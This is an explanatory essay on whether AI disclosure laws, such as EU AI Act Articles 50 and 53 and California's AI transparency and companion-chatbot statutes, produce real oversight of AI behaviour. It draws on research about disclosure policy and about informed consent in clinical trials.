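# Do requirements to disclose AI use produce real oversight of AI behaviour?

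## What do AI disclosure laws require, and what would count as oversight?

An AI disclosure law requires a company or public body to give out specified information about an AI system. The information may be a one-line on-screen notice to a customer that the "agent" in the chat window is software, a long document about a model's training, or a report to a government office about an accident. Such a duty is called a disclosure mandate, and whoever owes the information is the discloser. Doctors, websites and banks have had similar duties for decades, but the main AI versions began to apply only in 2025 and 2026.

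Most of these duties let a company keep offering the same system once it makes the required statement, leaving it to other people to act on what they learn. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's AI transparency law, described the aim that way in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026): "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe." A company can therefore comply even if nobody acts on the statement or uses it to find and fix badly behaved AI systems.

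AI disclosure laws require three kinds of disclosure, which are easy to confuse because all of them are called transparency. An AI-use notice goes to an individual and discloses that the person is dealing with an AI system, or that AI made or helped make a decision or a piece of content. A transparency document goes to the public and describes how a developer built a model, tested it or plans to keep it safe. An incident report goes to an authority within a deadline and describes a particular harmful or dangerous event.

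### Notices that AI is in use

The broadest notice rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own business or public work, on customers, workers or citizens.

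The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* gives developers and deployers of AI systems two duties each. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to software that infers their emotions or sorts them by bodily traits. They must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

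These requirements have exceptions, some of them large. A news article needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, says that a spell-check does not count as review and that source code is exempt from the marking duty. It also says that a deployer of emotion-recognition software must disclose that the software is running but need not disclose its purpose. Under Article 50 alone, a store could therefore tell shoppers that a camera is reading their faces without telling them why.

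The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July, gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the package also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Those rules include data and technical documentation requirements for systems that can do serious damage. European law will therefore require chatbots to identify themselves for at least a year before most of the heavier duties on high-risk systems apply.

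California's counterpart is the AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, which took effect on the same day as Article 50. The original version applied to developers whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users. They had to offer users the option of a visible label on AI-made images, video and audio, embed a hidden label in the same material, and give the public a free tool for detecting such material. About eight weeks later, on 30 September 2026, SB 1000 amended the Act with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed the user threshold, so the Act now covers small developers too, and dropped the requirement to offer a visible label.

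The remaining requirements are a hidden label and a free tool for reading it. The label must give the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The rule doesn't cover text. In the bill text that CalMatters reproduces, the legislature finds that visible and hidden labels damage trust when they contradict each other, which appears to be why it kept only the hidden one. This is an odd form of notice, because a person scrolling past a fake photograph sees nothing unless they think to check it. Checking should get easier in January 2027, when large online platforms must start letting users inspect the hidden information where the picture appears.

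The third group of notice laws covers companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve US state laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear statement that the user is talking to an AI system. Some require it only at the start, while others require it to be repeated during long conversations. Washington also requires companies to stop a chatbot from presenting itself as human to any user.

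Unlike Article 50, all twelve of these laws also require the company to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm, and for referring that user to a crisis service. This is a rule about what the system does. Connecticut's law adds another such rule, which bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A companion-chatbot law is therefore partly a disclosure mandate and partly ordinary safety regulation, and any benefit could come from either part.

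### Documents about how a model was built

Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A developer of such a model has to produce several documents, and the European Commission's *Article 53* specifies who receives each one.

The fullest document is a technical file on the model, including how the developer trained and tested it and what the evaluations found. The developer must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities when they ask. Companies that want to build on the model get separate documentation, which should give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 53 requires the developer to publish only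 a summary of the content used for training.

That leaves the public with the training-data summary, the part that bears least on behaviour. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. A novelist can use it to look for signs that a developer trained on pirated books. Someone who wants to know whether the model gives dangerous medical advice can't find out from the summary, and the test results that might answer the question are confidential. California's AB 2013 also requires training-data disclosures.

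A developer that publishes an open-source model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and details of its design under a free licence doesn't have to provide the technical file or the package for other companies. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". This category automatically includes any model whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the AI Office can add others (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026).

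Incident reports are the only kind of disclosure about what a system did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Even as designed, such reporting depends on the developer noticing an event and deciding that it is serious enough to fall under the law.

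### What a notice leaves out

Suppose a chatbot opens a conversation with the line "I am an AI". A user with epilepsy asks whether they can stop taking their tablets, which make them tired, and the chatbot replies that it is fine to stop at once. This advice is dangerous because suddenly stopping epilepsy medication can cause severe seizures.

The company has fully complied with the chatbot notice in Article 50. The user knew from the start that the adviser was a machine. But the notice would have been word for word the same if the chatbot had told them to see their doctor first, so nobody can learn from it which of the two answers the system gives. It works the other way round as well. A chatbot that gave excellent medical advice while letting users believe it was a nurse would break the law, and the one that endangered its user would not, at least as far as Article 50 is concerned. (The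 Act leaves other legal duties in place, so the bad advice might still breach some other rule.)

The Commission argues that the notice still helps, because people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust it. The person with epilepsy might read "I am an AI" and ring a pharmacist before doing anything. Experiments would have to test whether people react like that. Even if they do, the notice only makes one user more careful. The company does not hear about the bad answer, and the chatbot can give the same advice to the next person who asks.

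Notices are better suited to fake content, where most of the harm comes from the concealment. A deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe does its damage by passing for real footage, so a label that people see and believe deals with the problem directly. California's hidden label could also help an investigator trace a fraudulent video to a particular company's system, including the version used and the time the video was made. Neither label would help with the epilepsy question, because the problem there is the content of the answer, and everybody already knows where it came from.

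### Detection, judgement and consequence

From here on, "oversight" means that someone can detect bad behaviour by an AI system, judge it against a standard, and impose a consequence. The later sections apply this test to every kind of disclosure they discuss.

Detection means that someone finds out what the system did, whether a regulator, a user, a journalist or an employee of the company. Judgement requires a standard for the behaviour and someone able to decide that it falls short. In the epilepsy case, a neurologist who saw the exchange could do this in seconds. A consequence is anything that gives the company a reason to change the system, such as a fine, an order to withdraw it, a damages award or the loss of customers. Oversight requires all three. Researchers who document a fault have detected and judged it, but if the company faces no consequence, the system may stay as it was.

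The test is demanding, and a disclosure mandate that fails it can still be worth having. Many people would say they have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, whatever follows from knowing. That is a respectable reason to require AI-use notices, but it is separate from the claim that notices restrain how AI systems behave.

The notice in the epilepsy case does badly on this test. Only the user saw the answer, and they had asked because they did not know it. Article 50 sets no standard for medical advice, so it gives no basis for judging the answer. The penalties are large, but they apply to a missing notice, not to the content of the answer.

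*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million. For small firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They must consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage those people suffered, so harm can increase a fine, but only if the notice duty was breached.

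California's penalties are smaller, but they add up. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators, puts the penalty under the AI Transparency Act at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A violation left uncorrected for a year would therefore cost a company about $1.8 million. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, even if an unmarked fake has deceived them. California's companion-chatbot law does let individuals sue, for $1,000 per violation, according to Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's guide to the state's AI rules.

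Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Article 53 by fining developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds, which include giving misleading information in reply to a request and refusing the Commission access to the model for an evaluation. The power to evaluate a model could satisfy the test for oversight where a published summary could not, because officials who can examine the model need not take the developer's word for how it behaves. This power is closer to inspection than to disclosure in the ordinary sense.

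Three other instruments are often discussed as alternatives or complements to disclosure. In an audit, an outside party examines a system or company against a stated standard. Certification is a formal finding that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it is often a condition of sale. Liability is a court-enforced legal duty to pay for harm.

California has begun to add some of these to its notice rules. In September 2026 it amended its companion-chatbot law through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires operators of such chatbots to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. It also lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, sue. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State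 AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), all the other AI and privacy bills it reviews from that legislative session leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General.

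## How is disclosure supposed to change behaviour?

The usual theory is that people who know more will choose differently, and companies will improve to avoid losing customers. Since 1997, for example, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. If enough diners see a C and eat elsewhere, the owner has a reason to clean the kitchen.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) calls this chain the action cycle. It analyses eighteen disclosure policies and concludes that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), divides the cycle into six parts. A law creates the duty, and the discloser produces the information. Users notice it and work out what it means for them, and some act on it. The discloser then notices what users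 are doing, works out why, and responds.

Disclosure can fail at any step. People tend to ignore information unless it is worth having, easy to understand and available when they decide. A grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. Hospital safety ratings mostly don't, because patients often have little choice of hospital and don't have the ratings in front of them when they choose one in the doctor's office. Companies can also misread their customers. A cereal maker losing sales of a sugary brand may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers want something healthier.

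Even when everyone responds to a disclosure, they may respond in ways that don't serve its purpose. Congress introduced nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. Fung and colleagues point out that a shopper may use the label to pick low-calorie cookies full of saturated fat, which does little to prevent heart disease. They would say that the label changed the shopper's behaviour but was not effective. Similarly, a customer might compare chatbots' safety documents and pick the chatbot with the longest one.

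### How the pressure drains away

Suppose a chatbot company has a million subscribers who each pay $100 a year. A new law makes the company publish the share of health questions that its chatbot answers dangerously, and the figure is four times its rivals'. Fixing the problem would cost $5 million a year. Suppose also that half of the subscribers get through the first step below, and half of those who reach each later step get through it.

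| Step | Subscribers remaining |
|---|---|
| Come across the figure | 500,000 |
| Read it | 250,000 |
| Understand it | 125,000 |
| Compare it with rivals' figures | 62,500 |
| Have another chatbot they could use | 31,250 |
| Switch | 15,625 |

The company loses 1.6% of its subscribers and about $1.6 million a year, so it is cheaper to leave the chatbot as it is. The company may not even notice the loss. If about 300,000 subscribers leave in an ordinary year, and that number varies by 20,000 in either direction, another 15,625 departures will not stand out.

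Perfecting one step would not give the company a financial reason to act. If everyone who came across the figure read it, the losses would double to $3.1 million, still less than the cost of the fix. Several steps would have to improve together. If all six rose from 50% to 61%, for instance, about 51,500 subscribers would leave, costing the company $5.2 million. A law that only makes a notice easier to read may therefore achieve very little.

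If a capable intermediary, such as a consumer group, reads the figures for every chatbot on the market and publishes a ranking with this company at the bottom, subscribers no longer have to find, read, understand or compare the figures themselves. They only have to see the group's warning, have an alternative and switch. If 30% of subscribers see the warning, half of those have an alternative, and half of those with an alternative switch, 75,000 people leave. The company loses $7.5 million, so the fix is worth paying for.

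Intermediaries can also act on disclosures without involving customers. US banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. According to Fung and colleagues, advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators consider it when a bank asks for permission to merge. A borrower could benefit without seeing the data.

Intermediaries can misinterpret disclosures. When US factories had to disclose their toxic emissions, journalists treated the weight of chemicals released as a measure of danger and wrote headlines about the "worst polluters". That encouraged managers to reduce the total weight, even though the danger to neighbours depended on how poisonous the chemicals were and how much of them people breathed in or drank.

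### Routes that need few readers

A company may also change its behaviour before any customer leaves. One reason is competition, since a company with good results will want to advertise them. In the simplest economic model, buyers then assume the worst about any seller who keeps quiet, so nearly everyone discloses and no law is necessary. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) doubt that real buyers are so suspicious. For example, film audiences don't seem to assume the worst when a studio hides a film from critics, as studios sometimes do when they expect bad reviews. These films at first do better than films that critics saw early and panned.

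Rivals also won't always expose each other's flaws. The maker of a low-nicotine cigarette may not want to frighten people off smoking, and a developer whose chatbot gives slightly less dangerous advice may not want to frighten people off chatbots. A mandate avoids this problem by requiring developers to disclose their bad results as well as their good ones.

Companies can change their behaviour to protect their reputation even when their sales aren't at risk. A manufacturer might cut its toxic emissions for this reason, although it would lose no money if the neighbours moved away. Some companies act in advance. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures.

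Loewenstein and colleagues call this kind of self-scrutiny the "telltale heart" effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. They suspect that companies either feel guilty about what they have to disclose or overestimate how many people are looking, as some restaurant chains may have done when they had to post calorie counts. If companies are only overestimating their audience, the effect may wear off once they learn hardly anyone looks.

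This route also works only if the disclosure contains something embarrassing. An executive might worry about publishing how often the company's AI gives dangerous answers, but has no reason to be embarrassed by a notice that says "I am an AI".

A reporting duty can also make a company learn about itself. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that having to report may prompt an internal review. The invented chatbot company would have to measure its rate of dangerous answers before publishing it, and its managers might not have known that rate. A safety officer who had been asking for a fix for years could use the figure to make a much stronger case.

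Disclosure can backfire, though, by easing the discloser's conscience. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a survey in which people imagined advising someone on how many jelly beans were in a jar and receiving a $50 bonus if that person guessed too high. They considered it less unethical to exaggerate the number when the other person knew about the bonus. In related experiments, disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest left the people receiving the advice worse off. The researchers use the term moral licensing for this effect, in which someone who has given a warning feels less responsible for what happens next. A company that has told users its chatbot makes mistakes might likewise feel less responsible for correcting those mistakes.

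Finally, disclosure is supposed to change behaviour by exposing companies to legal action if their statements are false. If a company says it tests every model for dangerous medical advice but doesn't, a regulator may be able to punish it, even if no customer ever read the statement. Orts similarly points out that a company that lies or hides important facts in its accounts can face both private lawsuits and government enforcement.

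Penalties for false statements only work when someone can check the statement. A fuel-economy figure can be checked, but nobody can prove that a doctor doesn't sincerely believe a patient is ideal for a clinical trial. "We take safety seriously" is much more like the doctor's opinion, and companies that fear lawsuits have good reason to write statements that are hard to disprove. The penalties also apply only to false statements, so a company that honestly publishes a terrible error rate would not face them.

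### The case that disclosure fails as a method

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of disclosure laws, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that the method itself is flawed and better drafting cannot fix it. They criticise laws that require an expert party to give standard information to someone facing an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to ask for the right information, disclosers have to interpret the request and assemble the information, and ordinary people have to find, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these steps rarely all succeed.

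Aspirin has more than twenty possible side effects, ranging from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. A doctor who must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would want to know about the drug has to decide whether to mention the most likely side effects or the worst ones. If the doctor lists them all to be safe, the patient won't take them in. Simpler wording doesn't solve this overload problem, because explaining something complicated in simple words takes a lot of words.

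Even a short, clear disclosure competes for attention with all the others a person receives, which is the accumulation problem. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage form designed by the US consumer finance regulator. The form did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers at a real closing receive at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages in total. No single agency has the authority to shrink the stack. The article compares people's attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker uses and nobody looks after.

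An AI-use notice can be a few words long, so overload is hardly an issue, but accumulation could be a serious one. As companies put AI into more products, people will see the notice more often and have less reason to stop and think about it.

To explain why legislators keep passing disclosure laws, Ben-Shahar and Schneider begin with what they call trouble stories, such as a family losing its house or a patient dying. These stories create pressure to act, and unneeded rules rarely produce comparable stories. Disclosure also looks cheap because the government spends almost nothing on it. It appeals both to people who like free markets and to people who care about personal autonomy, and companies usually prefer it to stricter rules. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which governs how lenders describe their loans, by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure law disappoints, lawmakers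 tend to conclude that it should require more disclosure.

The professors don't propose a general replacement for disclosure. They think legislators should work out which problems need regulation and design a solution for each. They also worry that disclosure takes the place of better rules. Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe themselves as strong supporters of disclosure, share that worry.

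They also respond to the point about intermediaries, arguing that reliable advisers are a substitute for disclosure laws and don't need them. For AI this is only partly right. A researcher can put thousands of medical questions to a public chatbot without anyone's permission, but cannot make the developer hand over its internal test results or the complaints it has received. Fung and colleagues make the general point that governments can compel disclosure but private parties cannot.

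### Which replies hold up

In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) says he agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but he objects that they never define failure. If a disclosure helps 14% of consumers make better decisions, whether it failed depends on what it cost and what it was for.

Craswell says disclosure can have a static purpose, helping people choose among products already on sale, and a dynamic one, giving sellers a reason to improve their products. Evidence that few people read a disclosure strongly suggests that it fails at the static purpose, but the disclosure may still achieve the dynamic one. In the invented example, over 98% of subscribers carried on as before, but the law would still have worked if the company had fixed its chatbot out of embarrassment before publishing the figure. Craswell also notes that the professors mention some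 moderate successes, particularly with rating systems, but don't discuss them.

This reply rebuts the claim that disclosure almost always fails, because that claim needs evidence about sellers as well as readers, but it doesn't show that any particular disclosure works. In *TMI?*, a review of the professors' later book, Bubb (2015) reaches a similar position. He finds their argument convincing for disclosures meant to support careful decisions, but points out that others are only meant to nudge people in some direction. An AI-use notice that taught people nothing about the system might still work as a nudge if it made them a little warier. Bubb would test each disclosure and keep the ones that work, which seems more sensible than a presumption against all of them.

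Another defence is that disclosure serves the people who do read it. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Craswell and to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, points out that even the latter two accept that sophisticated readers can sometimes benefit everyone else. If enough careful buyers avoid a bad product, the seller may improve it for all customers.

That argument holds only when the seller can't treat the careful buyers separately. If a hospital chain reads the test results and the developer repairs the one model that everybody uses, a teenager asking the same chatbot about pills benefits too. The teenager doesn't benefit if the developer instead sells the hospital chain a safer version. Another essay in The Regulatory Review warns that disclosure can widen inequality because better-off consumers use the information to get better deals or avoid harm. It also says that people take false comfort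 in assuming the terms can't be too bad, since some savvier customer would have driven the product off the market by now.

The most radical reply, from the same essay, is that bad disclosure is a symptom of missing rules about conduct. One of its examples is a car sale in which the dealer lets the buyer drive away before a lender has approved the loan. The dealer may have taken the buyer's old car in exchange, so if the loan falls through or becomes more expensive, the buyer is in a poor position to refuse new terms. A law against such sales would remove the trap, but a clearer form would not. The essay calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and also objects that companies can use warnings to defend against liability.

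This diagnosis is persuasive, and it fits the epilepsy case, where the notice did nothing to change the advice. But it is hardly a defence of disclosure. Like Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, it implies that disclosure is not enough on its own, though the two differ on what is missing. Disclosure also does not always crowd out rules about conduct, since the state companion-chatbot laws require both AI-use notices and suicide protocols.

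The professors' thesis also applies more narrowly than its title suggests. Orts asks whether they would abolish tax returns, which are mandated disclosures too. A tax return goes to an office that can examine it and send a bill, so it doesn't depend on the public reading anything. Incident reports and the technical files that go to the EU's AI Office are more like tax returns than mortgage forms. The professors' argument is strongest against AI-use notices and much weaker against documents that go to a competent authority.

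### What AI disclosures would need

If the action cycle is roughly right, users and intermediaries need information they can compare. Los Angeles inspectors, for example, score every restaurant on the same 100-point checklist. But if each AI developer chooses its own tests and decides what counts as a dangerous answer, their published error rates may not be comparable. Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, explains in her 2023 essay on AI, *Disclosure Dilemmas*, that disclosure laws generally rely on standardised, comparable information. She reports that US senators had suggested a "nutritional label" for AI systems.

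People also need an alternative they can choose. According to Fung and colleagues, US rules on labelling hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had little choice about where they worked and little power to change conditions. Someone who pays for a chatbot can often cancel and try another, but someone who learns that a welfare agency used AI to assess their claim cannot take it to a different agency. The notice is therefore of little use to them unless they can appeal or someone else can intervene.

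Someone who reads the disclosure, not necessarily the user, must be able to judge it and act on it. One official with medical advice and the authority to order a fix would be more useful than a million subscribers who click past a warning.

The hardest condition to meet for AI is probably verification. Fung and colleagues give the difficulty of verification as one reason state laws on disclosing hospital errors had proved ineffective. Few people are present when an error happens, and even the doctor may not realise it. Dangerous advice from a chatbot is at least as hard to catch, since often only the user sees it. Outsiders cannot check a company's count of dangerous answers unless they can see its records or test the system themselves.

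That kind of checking took decades to develop in corporate financial reporting. Graham recalls that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardised reports and left out railroads and banks. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually came to have a stake in keeping the system going, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises.

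## Do people read, understand and act on consent forms and privacy notices?

Disclosure has about as good a chance of working in clinical trials as it has anywhere. Before a patient joins a trial, researchers must explain its purpose, its risks and the alternative treatments, and they usually need the patient's signature on a consent form. The patient has a strong reason to pay attention and can normally ask a doctor or nurse questions, while someone clicking "accept" on a website rarely has either advantage.

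The duty to obtain informed consent in clinical trials goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and research on how well it works began to build up in the 1980s.

### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had to decide whether to join a trial or enrol their child. The table shows the share who understood the main things a consent form must explain.

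| What the participant had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| What randomisation is | 52.1% |

Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment each patient gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment such as a sugar pill. A patient who understands neither term may believe that the doctor has picked the better drug for them, when their treatment was chosen at random and may contain no drug.

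The figure for risks is probably too high. Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. People also did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, and Tam and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions overstate understanding.

People in the earliest stage of drug trials, which tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, were more likely than other participants to know about the risks. But they were less likely to understand the study's purpose and more likely to overlook how uncertain any benefit was.

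*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested patients with questionnaires. The share of participants who understood randomisation varied widely, from 10% in one study to 96% in one group in another. The 10% figure comes from a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. About 84% remembered reading the whole form, and 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% had a high level of knowledge when tested. So even a sincere statement that someone has read and understood a form is weak evidence that they have.

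In a study of 50 American cancer patients, 90% knew they had the right to withdraw, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

People may also know they have a right but not feel able to use it. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that they could refuse or withdraw, and Tam and colleagues suggest that some may not dare to because they fear their doctor's disapproval. A clearer form would do little to reduce that fear.

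All these percentages are less precise than they look. Some researchers questioned patients within an hour of the consent discussion and others years later, so the tests measure memory as well as understanding. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) examined 148 studies and found only three measuring tools with high-quality evidence that they work, and the most popular questionnaire was not one of them.

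Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in understanding of any topic over 30 years, even though the World Health Organization issued guidelines on good practice during that time and many researchers tried to improve consent. Perhaps understanding has reached a ceiling, or trials have become more complicated as fast as explanations have improved. Tam and colleagues say it is also possible that researchers did not try hard enough, or that the data could not reveal a modest gain.

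### Better forms and longer conversations

Many consent forms are too long and too hard to read. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, report that the forms for large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words, which would take an average adult over half an hour to read. A typical consent form requires the reading skills of a 16- or 17-year-old, but more than half of American adults read below the level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

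Researchers have been testing ways to improve informed consent for decades. In a 2004 review, Flory and Emanuel concluded that videos and better forms had achieved little, and that the most effective method was to have someone spend more time talking to each participant. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covered 54 attempts to raise understanding, all in randomised experiments. Improved forms significantly raised it in 9 of 22 attempts, extra discussion in 3 of 6, and videos and other multimedia in 5 of 16.

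The improved forms had a large effect on average, but much of it came from simulations in which people only imagined joining a trial. The forms raised scores by 2.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in simulations and by 0.57 in real trials, where the range of uncertainty included no effect.

Conversation has worked well in some real trials but not in others. In one experiment with 230 cancer patients, a phone call from a cancer nurse raised the average score from 66% to 83%. In an HIV study, scores went only from 60% to 63% after an extra talk with the enrolling doctor, a difference that could be due to chance.

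Two experiments on shorter consent forms had different results. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) studied 154 clinics enrolling HIV patients in a real trial called START. Half the clinics used a 5,927-word form and half used a 1,821-word form. The shorter form made little difference to patients' understanding. Among the 4,229 patients who answered the survey, 82% of those with the long form understood how the researchers would assign treatment, compared with 80% of those with the short one.

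Emanuel and colleagues took a 21-page consent form from a real trial of a stroke drug and wrote two versions in simpler language, one 14 pages long and the other 3. They randomly gave one of the three forms to each of 334 American adults, who were asked to imagine being patients deciding whether to join the trial.

| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reading time | 31 minutes | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
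| Average test score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Said they would be likely to join | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

The 14-page version did best overall, so shortening a form helps only up to a point. The 3-page version, which followed a template from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed no statistically significant improvement over the original. The FDA designed its template as a summary to go with the full form, but Emanuel and colleagues note that people who get a summary tend to ignore the longer document.

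One likely reason rewriting helped here and not in START is that the HIV patients in START could talk to clinic staff, and good staff can make up for a bad form. Nearly half of the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial. The American volunteers had only the form, so they are more like people reading a notice on a website. But they knew they would be tested, and the researchers put timers on the pages to encourage them to read. Most websites can't expect readers to pay that much attention.

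Electronic consent may improve understanding a little. Cohen, Byrom and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, found 20 studies that compared how well people understood electronic and paper consent. None found better understanding with paper, and six of the ten with the best tests found that people understood at least some topics better with electronic consent. These findings should be treated with some caution because the research team included employees of the drug company AstraZeneca and of Signant Health, which sells technology for clinical trials.

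Even people who know the facts may struggle to apply them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), participants got about 90% of the factual questions right whether they had seen a video or read a form. Only about 35% of each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference.

Some researchers now use AI to write the explanations. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a survey about cancer-trial forms summarised by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. More than 80% of participants said the summaries improved their understanding. The Argentine patients also thought they understood, which is a good reason to test people's understanding before believing this result. GPT-4 also made mistakes when it went beyond the original text.

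### Whether better information changes decisions

Disclosure can put pressure on someone only if people act differently because of it. Trials make this convenient to measure, because researchers can count who joins.

*Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (Parker, Mongelli and colleagues, 2026) is a recently updated review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. It includes six studies, of 27,805 people in total, that compared ordinary information leaflets with ones that designers had improved by testing them on readers. About 6.8% of people joined a trial with the ordinary leaflet and 7.2% with the improved one, and the reviewers judge that the redesign made little or no difference. Adding a link to videos and other multimedia didn't help either.

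Reminders and more attractive offers increased recruitment, unlike better descriptions of the same trial. When researchers phoned people who hadn't replied to a letter, the share who joined rose from about 6% to 12%. Recruitment also rose, from 39% to 49%, when researchers ran the trial openly, so that people knew whether they were getting a placebo. Both results come from only two or three studies, but Parker and colleagues rate the evidence as strong.

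The better leaflets may still have influenced people's decisions. Understanding the trial might have led some to join and about as many others to stay away. Informed consent is also meant to let people make their own choice, not to raise recruitment, so a patient who understands the risks and signs anyway has still gained something.

Some evidence also suggests that information can put people off. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes a 1998 review in which people given more information and more time to think tended to be less willing to take part. In the stroke experiment, fewer people also said they would join after reading either of the clearer forms, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

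So a trial with serious drawbacks might lose a few volunteers if its organisers described it better. The leaflet studies suggest that the loss would usually be too small to make anyone redesign the trial. Patients are also deciding about their own bodies, so they ought to pay more attention than people do to a software update.

### Who checks the trial itself

Medical research does not rely on the consent form alone. Before a trial can recruit anybody, a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) normally has to review and approve the plan for the whole study, including the form. In START, for example, the local committees approved both consent forms as part of the trial's plan.

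An ethics committee can reject a dangerous trial even if the consent form describes the danger clearly. This protects patients who don't know what randomisation means as well as those who read every page. The committee can exercise oversight by detecting a problem in the plan, judging it against ethical standards and refusing permission before any patient sees the paperwork.

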